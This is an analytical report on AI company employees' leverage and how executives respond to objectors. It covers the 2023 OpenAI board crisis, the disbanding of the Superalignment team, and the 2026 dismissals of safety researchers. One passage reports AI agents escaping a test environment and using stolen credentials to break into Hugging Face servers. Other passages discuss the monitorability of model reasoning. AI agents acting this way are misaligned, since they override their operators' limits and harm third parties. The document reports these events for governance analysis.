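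*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) counts 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers up to March 2025. They included lawsuits and resignations, but the most common were anonymous leaks to the press and quiet internal protests such as petitions, with 33 of each. The threshold model would predict this, since these are among the safer ways to object. Of the 153 actions, 43 were about pay, benefits and other working conditions, and 22 were pro-Palestinian or anti-war.

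The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla notes that newspapers may have lost interest, but also argues that successes have become rarer because companies adapted. They retaliate more often, and some sign contracts that bar them from cancelling because of worker pressure. In the earlier formula, such a clause means the company loses more by giving way, so more people have to threaten to leave before it makes sense for the company to agree.

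In interviews with Sum and colleagues, organisers described several ways employers had weakened campaigns. After one company laid people off, others feared they would be next, which made organising difficult. Another company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks. A third offered every employee money to leave, and most of the organisers accepted and left, which ended the union. Some who took the money later struggled to find equally good jobs.

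These interviews are limited evidence about frontier AI companies. The sample included customer support and gig workers, and was drawn from people already active in organising. A senior AI researcher is easier to protect and harder to replace than most of the interviewees, but many other employees of AI companies are in a similar position to them.

Even a large group can achieve little once its members have no work to withhold, as a dispute at Oracle shows. In April 2026, more than 600 laid-off employees signed a letter asking for better severance pay and longer healthcare cover. According to Bansal, the company replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, but the terms did not change.

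### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI, by contrast, stood to lose almost its entire staff. In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a for-profit business to raise money and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control so that the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity would come before profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from testimony at a 2026 trial. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

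The directors had been worried about Altman for some time. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had prepared a report at other directors' request that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board's reasons for firing Altman concerned his honesty and his resistance to its oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

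According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether his statement was true, she said no. Altman testified that he considered himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

The board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, decided to leave too. The directors had not consulted Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, feared that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse. He testified that he tried to hire Altman and Brockman before they could join a competitor or start a new company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft then offered jobs to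 all of OpenAI's staff.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees who had expected cash within months now had to consider that their shares might lose most of their value.

On 20 November staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported the same day, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that he deeply regretted taking part in the dismissal. Eventually 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees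 signed, or more than 95 percent.

The directors looked for alternatives and discussed a merger with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive of OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto (2026), but no merger followed. On 21 November, four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

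### Why the threat worked

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. If they had done so, the board would have controlled a company with 32 employees, and it couldn't have hired hundreds of replacements who already knew OpenAI's models. Some may have been bluffing, since people who choose to work at a start-up don't always want to join a company the size of Microsoft, but the directors couldn't safely count on that.

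Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. An employee usually has to find a new job before resigning, but all 770 already had one available at Microsoft, along with their colleagues and a supply of chips. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much the same work. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. The full amount would average nearly $38 million per employee, though Microsoft probably wouldn't have divided it equally.

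The offer also weakened the board's reason for holding out. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have kept building powerful AI outside the nonprofit's control. A director who wanted more careful development could therefore have made things worse by holding out.

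Signing carried little risk. The board could hardly punish almost the whole staff, and the signers included senior figures such as Murati, whom it had briefly made interim chief executive. As more employees signed, it may have become riskier not to, because anyone who hadn't supported Altman's return could have ended up working for him. The threshold model would predict a cascade under these conditions even if many employees had no strong opinion about Altman.

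The central demand was also simple. The board could reinstate Altman with a single vote, and everybody would know whether it had. A demand for more careful development would have been harder to enforce, since a company can announce a new committee or an extra round of tests and then argue that this is enough.

Finally, staff, investors and Altman, the dismissed chief executive, all wanted him reinstated. Managers who face a petition can usually offer bonuses to some signers or move others to different projects, but OpenAI's directors had few managers on their side to do this. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft were pushing for Altman's return and a new board. According to Atkins, Nadella denied in court that he had demanded the reinstatement, but Microsoft's job offer put pressure on the board either way.

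### Staff power or financial interest?

The Brookings commentary treats these events as evidence of researchers' power, and the testimony partly supports this. The directors had clear legal authority to choose the chief executive, and almost no employees belonged to the small group that controlled the company, yet the directors reversed their decision within days. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, a realistic fear only because the staff were so hard to replace.

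The other reading is that employees were mostly protecting their shares, and that they defeated a board whose job was to restrain the company. OpenAI had designed the nonprofit's control so that directors could act against investors' wishes, but when they tried, both employees and investors opposed them. On this reading, scarce skills gave employees the power to win, but financial interest explains why so many of them wanted the same outcome.

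The signatures alone don't show how much the money mattered. At least two prominent signers had serious doubts about Altman. Murati had raised concerns about him with the board, and Sutskever had written the case for dismissing him. They may have asked for his return to save their colleagues' work, the mission or their own wealth. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to Particle News, but having a financial interest in the company had not stopped him from voting to remove Altman.

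The board's conduct also helps explain the result. Lopatto reported from the trial that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story, and Nadella said he never got clear answers about the directors' reasons. Most employees had not seen Sutskever's report. With their jobs and savings at risk, they had to choose between a familiar chief executive and directors who would not explain themselves. Some might have supported the dismissal if they had known what the directors knew. This board's failure is therefore weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it prepared its staff and investors for such a decision.

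The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit concerned OpenAI's obligations as a nonprofit, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

A later dispute at OpenAI shows more about employees' leverage over safety. The company had a Superalignment team that studied how to control extremely powerful AI, work that Sutskever called the most important for the long term. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team shortly afterwards. Its researchers were still scarce, but they did not threaten to leave en masse over the decision. Microsoft had not offered to hire everyone who objected, and keeping the team had no obvious benefit for the value of employees' shares.

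## How executives weigh keeping, sidelining or firing an objector

OpenAI's directors could not replace 738 people in November 2023, but an executive who faces one objector can fire that person, put up with the objections, or keep the person on staff with less influence. Executives have to weigh these options before they know how the objector, colleagues and the press will react.

### What a dismissal costs

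A company pays as much to replace a researcher it fires as one who resigns. After a firing, colleagues may leave too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024. He estimated that about 30 of its staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up".

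Executives can't tell from such a count how many people would follow one dismissed colleague, because staff leave for many reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder and OpenAI's head of alignment science, moved to Anthropic that month. According to NBC DFW, Schulman wanted to return to hands-on technical work and said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". His statement doesn't establish why he left, because people who leave on good terms have reasons to be polite.

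A dismissal may also make recruitment harder. OpenAI's share awards came to about $6 billion in 2025, so if a reputation for firing objectors forced it to raise them by 1 percent, it would pay an extra $60 million a year. The evidence that reputation affects hiring in AI is mostly indirect, such as the moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. Lazzaro suggested that engineers might also avoid a reckless company for fear of being blamed for the harm. Some recruits, however, may prefer a company with fewer internal arguments.

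The objector may go public or sue. Even under at-will employment, a claim of illegal retaliation can force executives to hand over messages and testify. OpenAI won the case Elon Musk brought, but the trial made public what Mira Murati and Helen Toner thought of Sam Altman's honesty.

The damage depends on who is paying attention at the time. In 2026, 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI shortly after it confidentially filed to go public, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Their subpoena covered advertising, user data and internal policies. A safety researcher who made an accusation in those months would have had an audience of officials already investigating the company and investors deciding what its shares were worth.

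### What it costs to keep an objector

An unhappy employee may leak information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns that leaks of tacit knowledge about how a company develops its models could harm national security and competitiveness, and also mentions commercially sensitive details such as release schedules. The warning is about outside reviewers, but many employees know far more than a reviewer would. Executives have some reason to worry, since anonymous leaks were among the most common actions in Abdalla's count of protests at Google and Microsoft. Firing the employee cuts off their access to new secrets, but they still remember the old ones and have less reason to protect the company.

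Objectors can also cause delay, especially if a release needs their approval or test results. Whether the delay is a loss depends on whether they are right. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A company that fires people for raising such problems may save weeks on one release but miss a serious fault in another, so executives who count only the delay will overestimate the benefit of firing them.

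Managers may worry more about their authority. If a researcher refuses an assignment and keeps the same job, colleagues learn that they can refuse too. In the threshold model, one visible objector who goes unpunished may be enough to prompt a second person to object. Firing an objector can instead have a chilling effect, in which staff keep quiet because they have seen others punished. Kokotajlo used the phrase to describe pressure on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. This silence makes a company easier to run, but it also keeps executives from hearing about problems that staff have noticed.

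### A condition for dismissal

A company that considers only its own costs will dismiss an objector when

**b > r + f + q × c**

Here b is the benefit the company expects from avoiding leaks, delay and further objections by dismissing the objector, minus the value of any warnings it would lose. The cost of replacing the objector is r, and the expected cost of replacing colleagues who also leave is f. The probability of a public dispute is q, and its cost is c, which includes legal fees, harder recruiting and trouble with regulators, customers and investors.

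Suppose, with invented figures, that firing an objector would benefit the company by $60 million. Replacing the objector would cost $20 million, and one colleague would also leave, costing another $20 million. A 30% chance of a public dispute costing $100 million adds an expected $30 million. The total cost is $70 million, so the company keeps the objector. If the company can get the objector to sign an agreement not to criticise it after leaving, the chance of a dispute might fall to 10%. The total cost would then be $50 million, and the company would fire the objector.

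| Situation | Replacement | Followers | Expected cost of a dispute | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No silence agreement | $20m | $20m | $30m | $70m | Keep |
| Silence agreement | $20m | $20m | $10m | $50m | Dismiss |
| Silence agreement, two followers | $20m | $40m | $10m | $70m | Keep |
| Easily replaced objector, no silence agreement | $2m | $2m | $30m | $34m | Dismiss |

In the first two cases, the decision changes at a 0.2 chance of a dispute. Few executives could say with confidence whether that chance is 0.1 or 0.3, so two sensible people with the same information could decide differently. A second loyal colleague would cancel the effect of the silence agreement.

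The last case uses the $2 million replacement cost from the earlier example about safety staff. Such a person's protection comes almost entirely from the threat of publicity. The company does better to keep them only if the chance of a dispute exceeds 0.56, compared with 0.2 for the researcher who is harder to replace. Silence agreements therefore remove most of an easily replaced objector's protection.

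The condition leaves out anger, loyalty and principle. Some executives would keep a critic even if doing so hurt the company, because they think criticism is healthy, while others would fire one to make a point even if the company ended up worse off. The condition also treats the dismissal as a single decision, although a company that expects many future objectors may fire the first to discourage the rest, even if that dismissal alone does the company more harm than good.

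### Why outsiders can rarely tell a reason from a pretext

Companies can have legitimate reasons to fire an employee who has also objected to a policy, such as passing confidential plans to a rival, ignoring security rules, mistreating colleagues or doing poor work. Protecting secrets is an especially strong reason at a frontier AI company, because a competitor or a foreign government could use them. If objecting to a policy made someone impossible to fire, an employee who expected to be fired for other reasons could prevent it by objecting first.

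A company's statement about a firing does little to show whether the stated reason is real or a pretext, because the company would issue much the same statement either way. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it cited a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Both sides can be partly right in such disputes, since a researcher may have broken a rule that the company enforced only because the researcher was a critic.

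A useful test is whether the company would have dismissed an employee who had raised no objections for the same act. To apply it, an outsider would need to know who else had broken the rule and what happened to them. The company holds those records and may have a duty to keep them private. The dismissed employee may know of similar cases but be unable to describe them without revealing more confidential information.

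A dismissed researcher's colleagues often know little more than the public does. Homewood et al. describe a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a company's safety framework (its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and nearly everyone else. Senior managers, directors and staff on other projects can all be among those who know less. Colleagues deciding whether to follow the researcher may therefore have to rely on how much they already trusted management.

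An independent reviewer could settle part of such a dispute. Homewood and colleagues propose that outside firms check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Employees may censor themselves, however, if they think managers will find out what they said. Companies could limit the risk of leaks by recording which files a reviewer opens or by keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. A review might establish that an objector's complaint was correct, but not why the company dismissed them.

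### Research on retaliation

The best-known figures on what happens to employee whistleblowers come from cases of accounting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of them and stayed anonymous in 37 percent of those cases. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

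The percentages imply that only about 17 employees were named, and that about 14 of them suffered one of these outcomes. The 82 percent figure combines dismissal with sidelining, so it doesn't show whether companies preferred to fire people or sideline them. The study also had no comparison group of similar employees who kept quiet, and some people would have lost their jobs in a fraud scandal anyway. But people who expected the worst retaliation may never have spoken up, in which case the figure understates the risk.

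The study did have a comparison group for auditors, who are paid to check a company's accounts. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when someone else revealed the fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that auditors who spoke up won more new clients. A safety researcher is also paid by a company that may not want to hear the test results, but has only that one employer, while an auditor has other clients.

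Money makes people more willing to expose fraud. In the same study, potential whistleblowers with a financial incentive were 23 percentage points more likely to do so. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in enforcement actions worth more than $1 million. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that this provision reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12 to 22 percent, depending on the method.

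Berger and Lee's result suggests that executives behave differently when they expect insiders to talk. It doesn't show that the law protected anyone from retaliation, because they measured only how often companies committed fraud. In the dismissal condition, a reward for reporting would raise the chance of a public dispute. However, an AI researcher who thinks a legal product is dangerous may have no violation to report and no reward to collect. Colleagues may also disagree about whether there is any danger, whereas a court can eventually confirm fraud.

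### Cheaper responses than dismissal

A company can often get most of the benefit of dismissing an objector by moving them to another project instead. Suppose the move would bring $45 million of the $60 million benefit, and the researcher's work on the new project would be worth $10 million less. If there is a one in ten chance that the researcher will resign anyway and cause the full $70 million in costs, the company's expected gain is $28 million. Dismissal would lose the company $10 million, or gain it $10 million if the researcher signed a silence agreement. If the chance of resignation were one in two, the expected gain from reassignment would be zero.

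Reassigning an objector also attracts less attention than firing one, because it is harder to explain to a journalist why a change of team matters. The move may not be a punishment, since companies reorganise often and someone who dislikes their new role may have been doing the old one badly.

Managers at a frontier AI company can also withhold computing power from an objector. Without it, a researcher can't run the experiments that would test an idea or persuade colleagues. Managers seldom have to say that they are blocking anyone, because no company has enough chips and every team has some requests refused. To show unfair treatment, a team would have to compare its requests with everyone else's.

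Dissolving a team goes further. Its members may keep their jobs and even their research topics, but they lose a shared budget and a leader who can argue for it. A raise is less hostile, but for someone with a moral objection it may do little except make resigning more expensive.

A company can respond to a complaint while keeping control of the decision by making a partial concession, such as running one more test or setting up a committee. In May 2024, the month it disbanded the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions. It said the following month that Schulman would join, but he left the company in August. Executives give up little by creating a committee that can only make recommendations, although they may find it awkward to ignore its advice if that advice becomes public.

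### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. Compute is computing power, chiefly time on the chips that train and run AI models.

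Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount through its ordinary quarterly budget, and the company's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

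The promise was vague, which made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth. The wording also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to work on the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that computing power used by other teams counted.

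It is unclear whether OpenAI was punishing anyone. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Another said the trouble had existed from the start, which would suggest OpenAI just valued other work more. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and people on any research team are likely to think it deserves more chips. But their accounts agree that the team had trouble getting chips, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

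Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and played no part in directing the team during its last six months. The sources told Kahn that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Sutskever and Leike, the team's two leaders, left within days of each other in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that much more effort should go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models.

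Altman said Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman then published a longer reply, thanking Leike and saying that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They stressed rigorous testing of the systems OpenAI was building and said they would accept delayed releases to meet safety requirements. The reply did not mention the 20 percent promise. In August, Altman said OpenAI was still committed to keeping 20 percent of its computing resources for "safety initiatives", a much broader category that could include testing its current products.

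OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Leike, who had helped lead the work, continued it at Anthropic, a rival, where his research included how weaker supervisors can train stronger models. Sutskever helped start Safe Superintelligence, another company.

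If OpenAI's executives were trying to avoid a public dispute, they failed. Leike had not been fired, but his resignation drew attention to the company's treatment of safety, and reporters soon found out about the missing computing power. As in the example, a sidelined researcher resigned and the company suffered most of the harm that firing him would have caused. The company was able to use the chips for other work, and it kept growing, but outsiders don't know whether its executives thought that was worth the dispute.

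### Reorganisations since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then. Its AGI Readiness team broke up in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In early 2026 the company disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the goal of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams and gave the leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

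In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in a role that combined research and safety, and the head of safety systems left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics said that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, since a researcher who joins a project early can influence its design but may find it harder to oppose a launch that their own manager wants.

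The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and TNW noted that both sides agreed senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate risks. They disagreed about whether that amounted to disbanding the team.

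An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave a more favourable account of the company's research that spring. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes roon as writing that the alignment team still existed and was among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. According to roon, OpenAI usually dissolves a team because of the people in it and continues the work. Roon belongs to the alignment team, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

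Breaking up a team can reduce its members' leverage even if all the research continues. Twenty-five people who work together can find out in an afternoon how many would resign over a decision. Once they are spread across ten teams, each may be the only objector on their new team and has to guess what the other 24 would do.

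## What firing objectors has cost the companies

A company that dismisses an objector can lose staff, recruits and goodwill, but outsiders usually see only the bad publicity. The best-documented cases are at Google, which parted with the two leaders of its AI ethics team in 2020 and 2021, and at OpenAI, which has dismissed several people who worked on safety since 2024. In each case, the company and the employee disagreed about the reason for the departure.

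| Person | What they had objected to or worked on | Company's account | Employee's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | An order to withdraw a critical research paper | She resigned | Google fired her |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | She took confidential files | She was raising concerns about discrimination |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak protection against theft of secrets | He leaked information | He shared a harmless document for comment |
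| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Sexual content in ChatGPT | She discriminated against a male colleague | The accusation is false |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Worked with an outside evaluator | He mishandled sensitive information | Talking to the evaluator was his job |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Promoted slower AI development | She mishandled sensitive information | She opened an executive's email by accident |
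| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Sought limits on models that are hard to monitor | He mishandled sensitive information | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a break-in by the company's own AI. According to ABC News, OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed to complete a task.

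OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records of the hack. Their report in late August described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar promise. The dismissals came less than three weeks later.

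OpenAI has not published what any of the three did. On 9 October it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the three had broken its policies more than once, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

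Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him which messages were the problem or put anything in writing.

Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Today's models often write out their reasoning before they act, and people or software can read it for signs of deception. This check would not work on a model designed to reason without writing anything down. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

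Wang managed safety programmes and coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. She wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT department never removed it when she asked.

The three defended themselves at more length in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they made public on 8 October. According to the letter, Wang couldn't tell the executive's messages from her own in her inbox, opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. They wrote that Balesni had worked with the knowledge of board members and senior executives and had checked with his managers. All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a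 less monitorable technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had damaged their own efforts to limit such techniques.

### Comparing the two accounts

Korbak heard that the problem was METR, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told reporters. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But the company also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it. A manager may have given Korbak an incomplete summary of the reasons, or OpenAI may have widened its explanation once the dispute became public.

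The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still working out its procedures for such an investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak followed the policies as they stood at the time. To judge these claims, an outsider would need to see the written rules, Korbak's messages and how OpenAI treated other staff who had sent similar ones. METR has presumably kept what it received, but it declined to comment to NPR. Its silence is weak evidence for either side because it depends on AI companies for access.

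Wang agrees that she opened the email, so the dispute in her case is narrower. If her account is complete, dismissal seems a harsh response to an accident that she reported herself. OpenAI says each problem was part of a pattern, which could explain the harshness, but no one can judge that unless the company describes the other violations.

It is also unclear how far the three were objectors. Their letter doesn't describe any decision that they all opposed. Balesni's work came closest to objection, since he wanted limits on designs that OpenAI might want to use. Wang's support for pacing can't explain much about the dismissal by itself, because 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing and the company dismissed three people. The accusation that OpenAI punished employees for working closely with outsiders fits Korbak and Balesni better than Wang.

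### The letter's recommendations and what followed

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not to use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. Finally, they asked it to publicly support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, with written rules so that staff would know what they could share.

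In a memo that staff received the day before the letter became public, an unnamed OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with all of this and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Agreeing required little of OpenAI at that stage, because the recommendations set no deadlines and the company had already promised to follow the first one. The promise about monitoring would become hard to keep only if a less monitorable design turned out to work much better.

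The agreements that OpenAI signed with outside assessors in November are a better test. They covered four organisations, including METR, so OpenAI did not break off that relationship, as had been feared. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House and did not mention the pledge.

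The published terms support that criticism. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. The rules limit what the team can see, but OpenAI agreed that the team may disclose those limits publicly. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic.

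It would be a mistake to credit or blame the firings for these terms, because OpenAI had made its pledge and signed the accord before the dispute became public. The accusation may have made it more awkward to exclude METR, or executives may have become more nervous about letting outsiders in. Apollo Research's inclusion counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because Balesni was a founding member of Apollo and a company trying to cut off everyone close to the three would be unlikely to have invited it.

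The firings caused an argument inside OpenAI, and Forlini described continuing controversy among the staff. But no threat to quit like that of November 2023 followed, although the three fired employees ended their letter with a staff slogan from that crisis, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". In 2023 employees all had a job offer from Microsoft and a demand that everyone understood, whereas in 2026 they had no collective offer and most could not know whether the accusations were true.

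OpenAI also lost people who would take time to replace. Korbak had been studying why its newest models were becoming harder to monitor, and Wang had helped lead a programme of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If replacing each person cost $2 million, the invented figure used earlier for safety staff, losing all three would cost OpenAI $6 million, about what it awarded four average employees in shares in 2025. That total excludes the cost of missing any fault in a future model that one of the three would have found.

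### Google's ethics researchers, 2020 and 2021

Enough time has passed since Google's break with Timnit Gebru to look for long-term effects. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, they and several co-authors, including academics outside Google, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that large language models used a lot of energy, absorbed biases from their training data and produced fluent text that readers could mistake for a sign of understanding. That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

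Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed it. Otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise Google's record on diversity. On 2 December the company told her that it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, and that the email was not what it expected of a manager. Gebru denied resigning and said Google had fired her. Either way, she had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and Google preferred losing her to meeting them.

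Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant work and had been submitted for internal review only a day before it was due. Colleagues answered that reviewers had often approved papers at equally short notice. Outsiders can rarely compare a company's treatment of an objector with its treatment of other employees. Here the comparison makes the short notice look like a weak reason to object to the paper, but it does not settle whether the paper was good enough or whether the email justified an immediate exit.

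About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outside supporters signed a protest letter. A week after the news broke, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review and apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but he did not apologise for the decision. Members of the Ethical AI team asked Google to reinstate Gebru, but it did not.

Mitchell, the remaining leader, criticised the decision in public and used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality. Both accounts could be accurate. An employee gathering evidence of mistreatment may have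 to copy files against company rules, which gives her employer a defensible reason to fire her.

Two engineers resigned in early 2021 over Gebru's treatment. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had been Gebru's boss, left for Apple that spring. He had publicly supported her but didn't cite the dispute as his reason for leaving. Two more members of the team left in 2022 for a research institute Gebru had founded. There may have been other departures that didn't become public, but the known ones are few compared with the 2,700 signatures.

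Google did change some procedures. It put its responsible AI work under a new leader, Marian Croak, said it would handle senior staff departures differently, and tied part of some executives' pay to diversity goals. The research division also promised a clearer review process, starting with a questionnaire to identify sensitive projects. A clearer process would help authors know what to expect, but Google would still make the final decision. Reporters had found in December 2020 that, for at least three papers, managers had asked researchers to avoid presenting the company's technology in a negative light.

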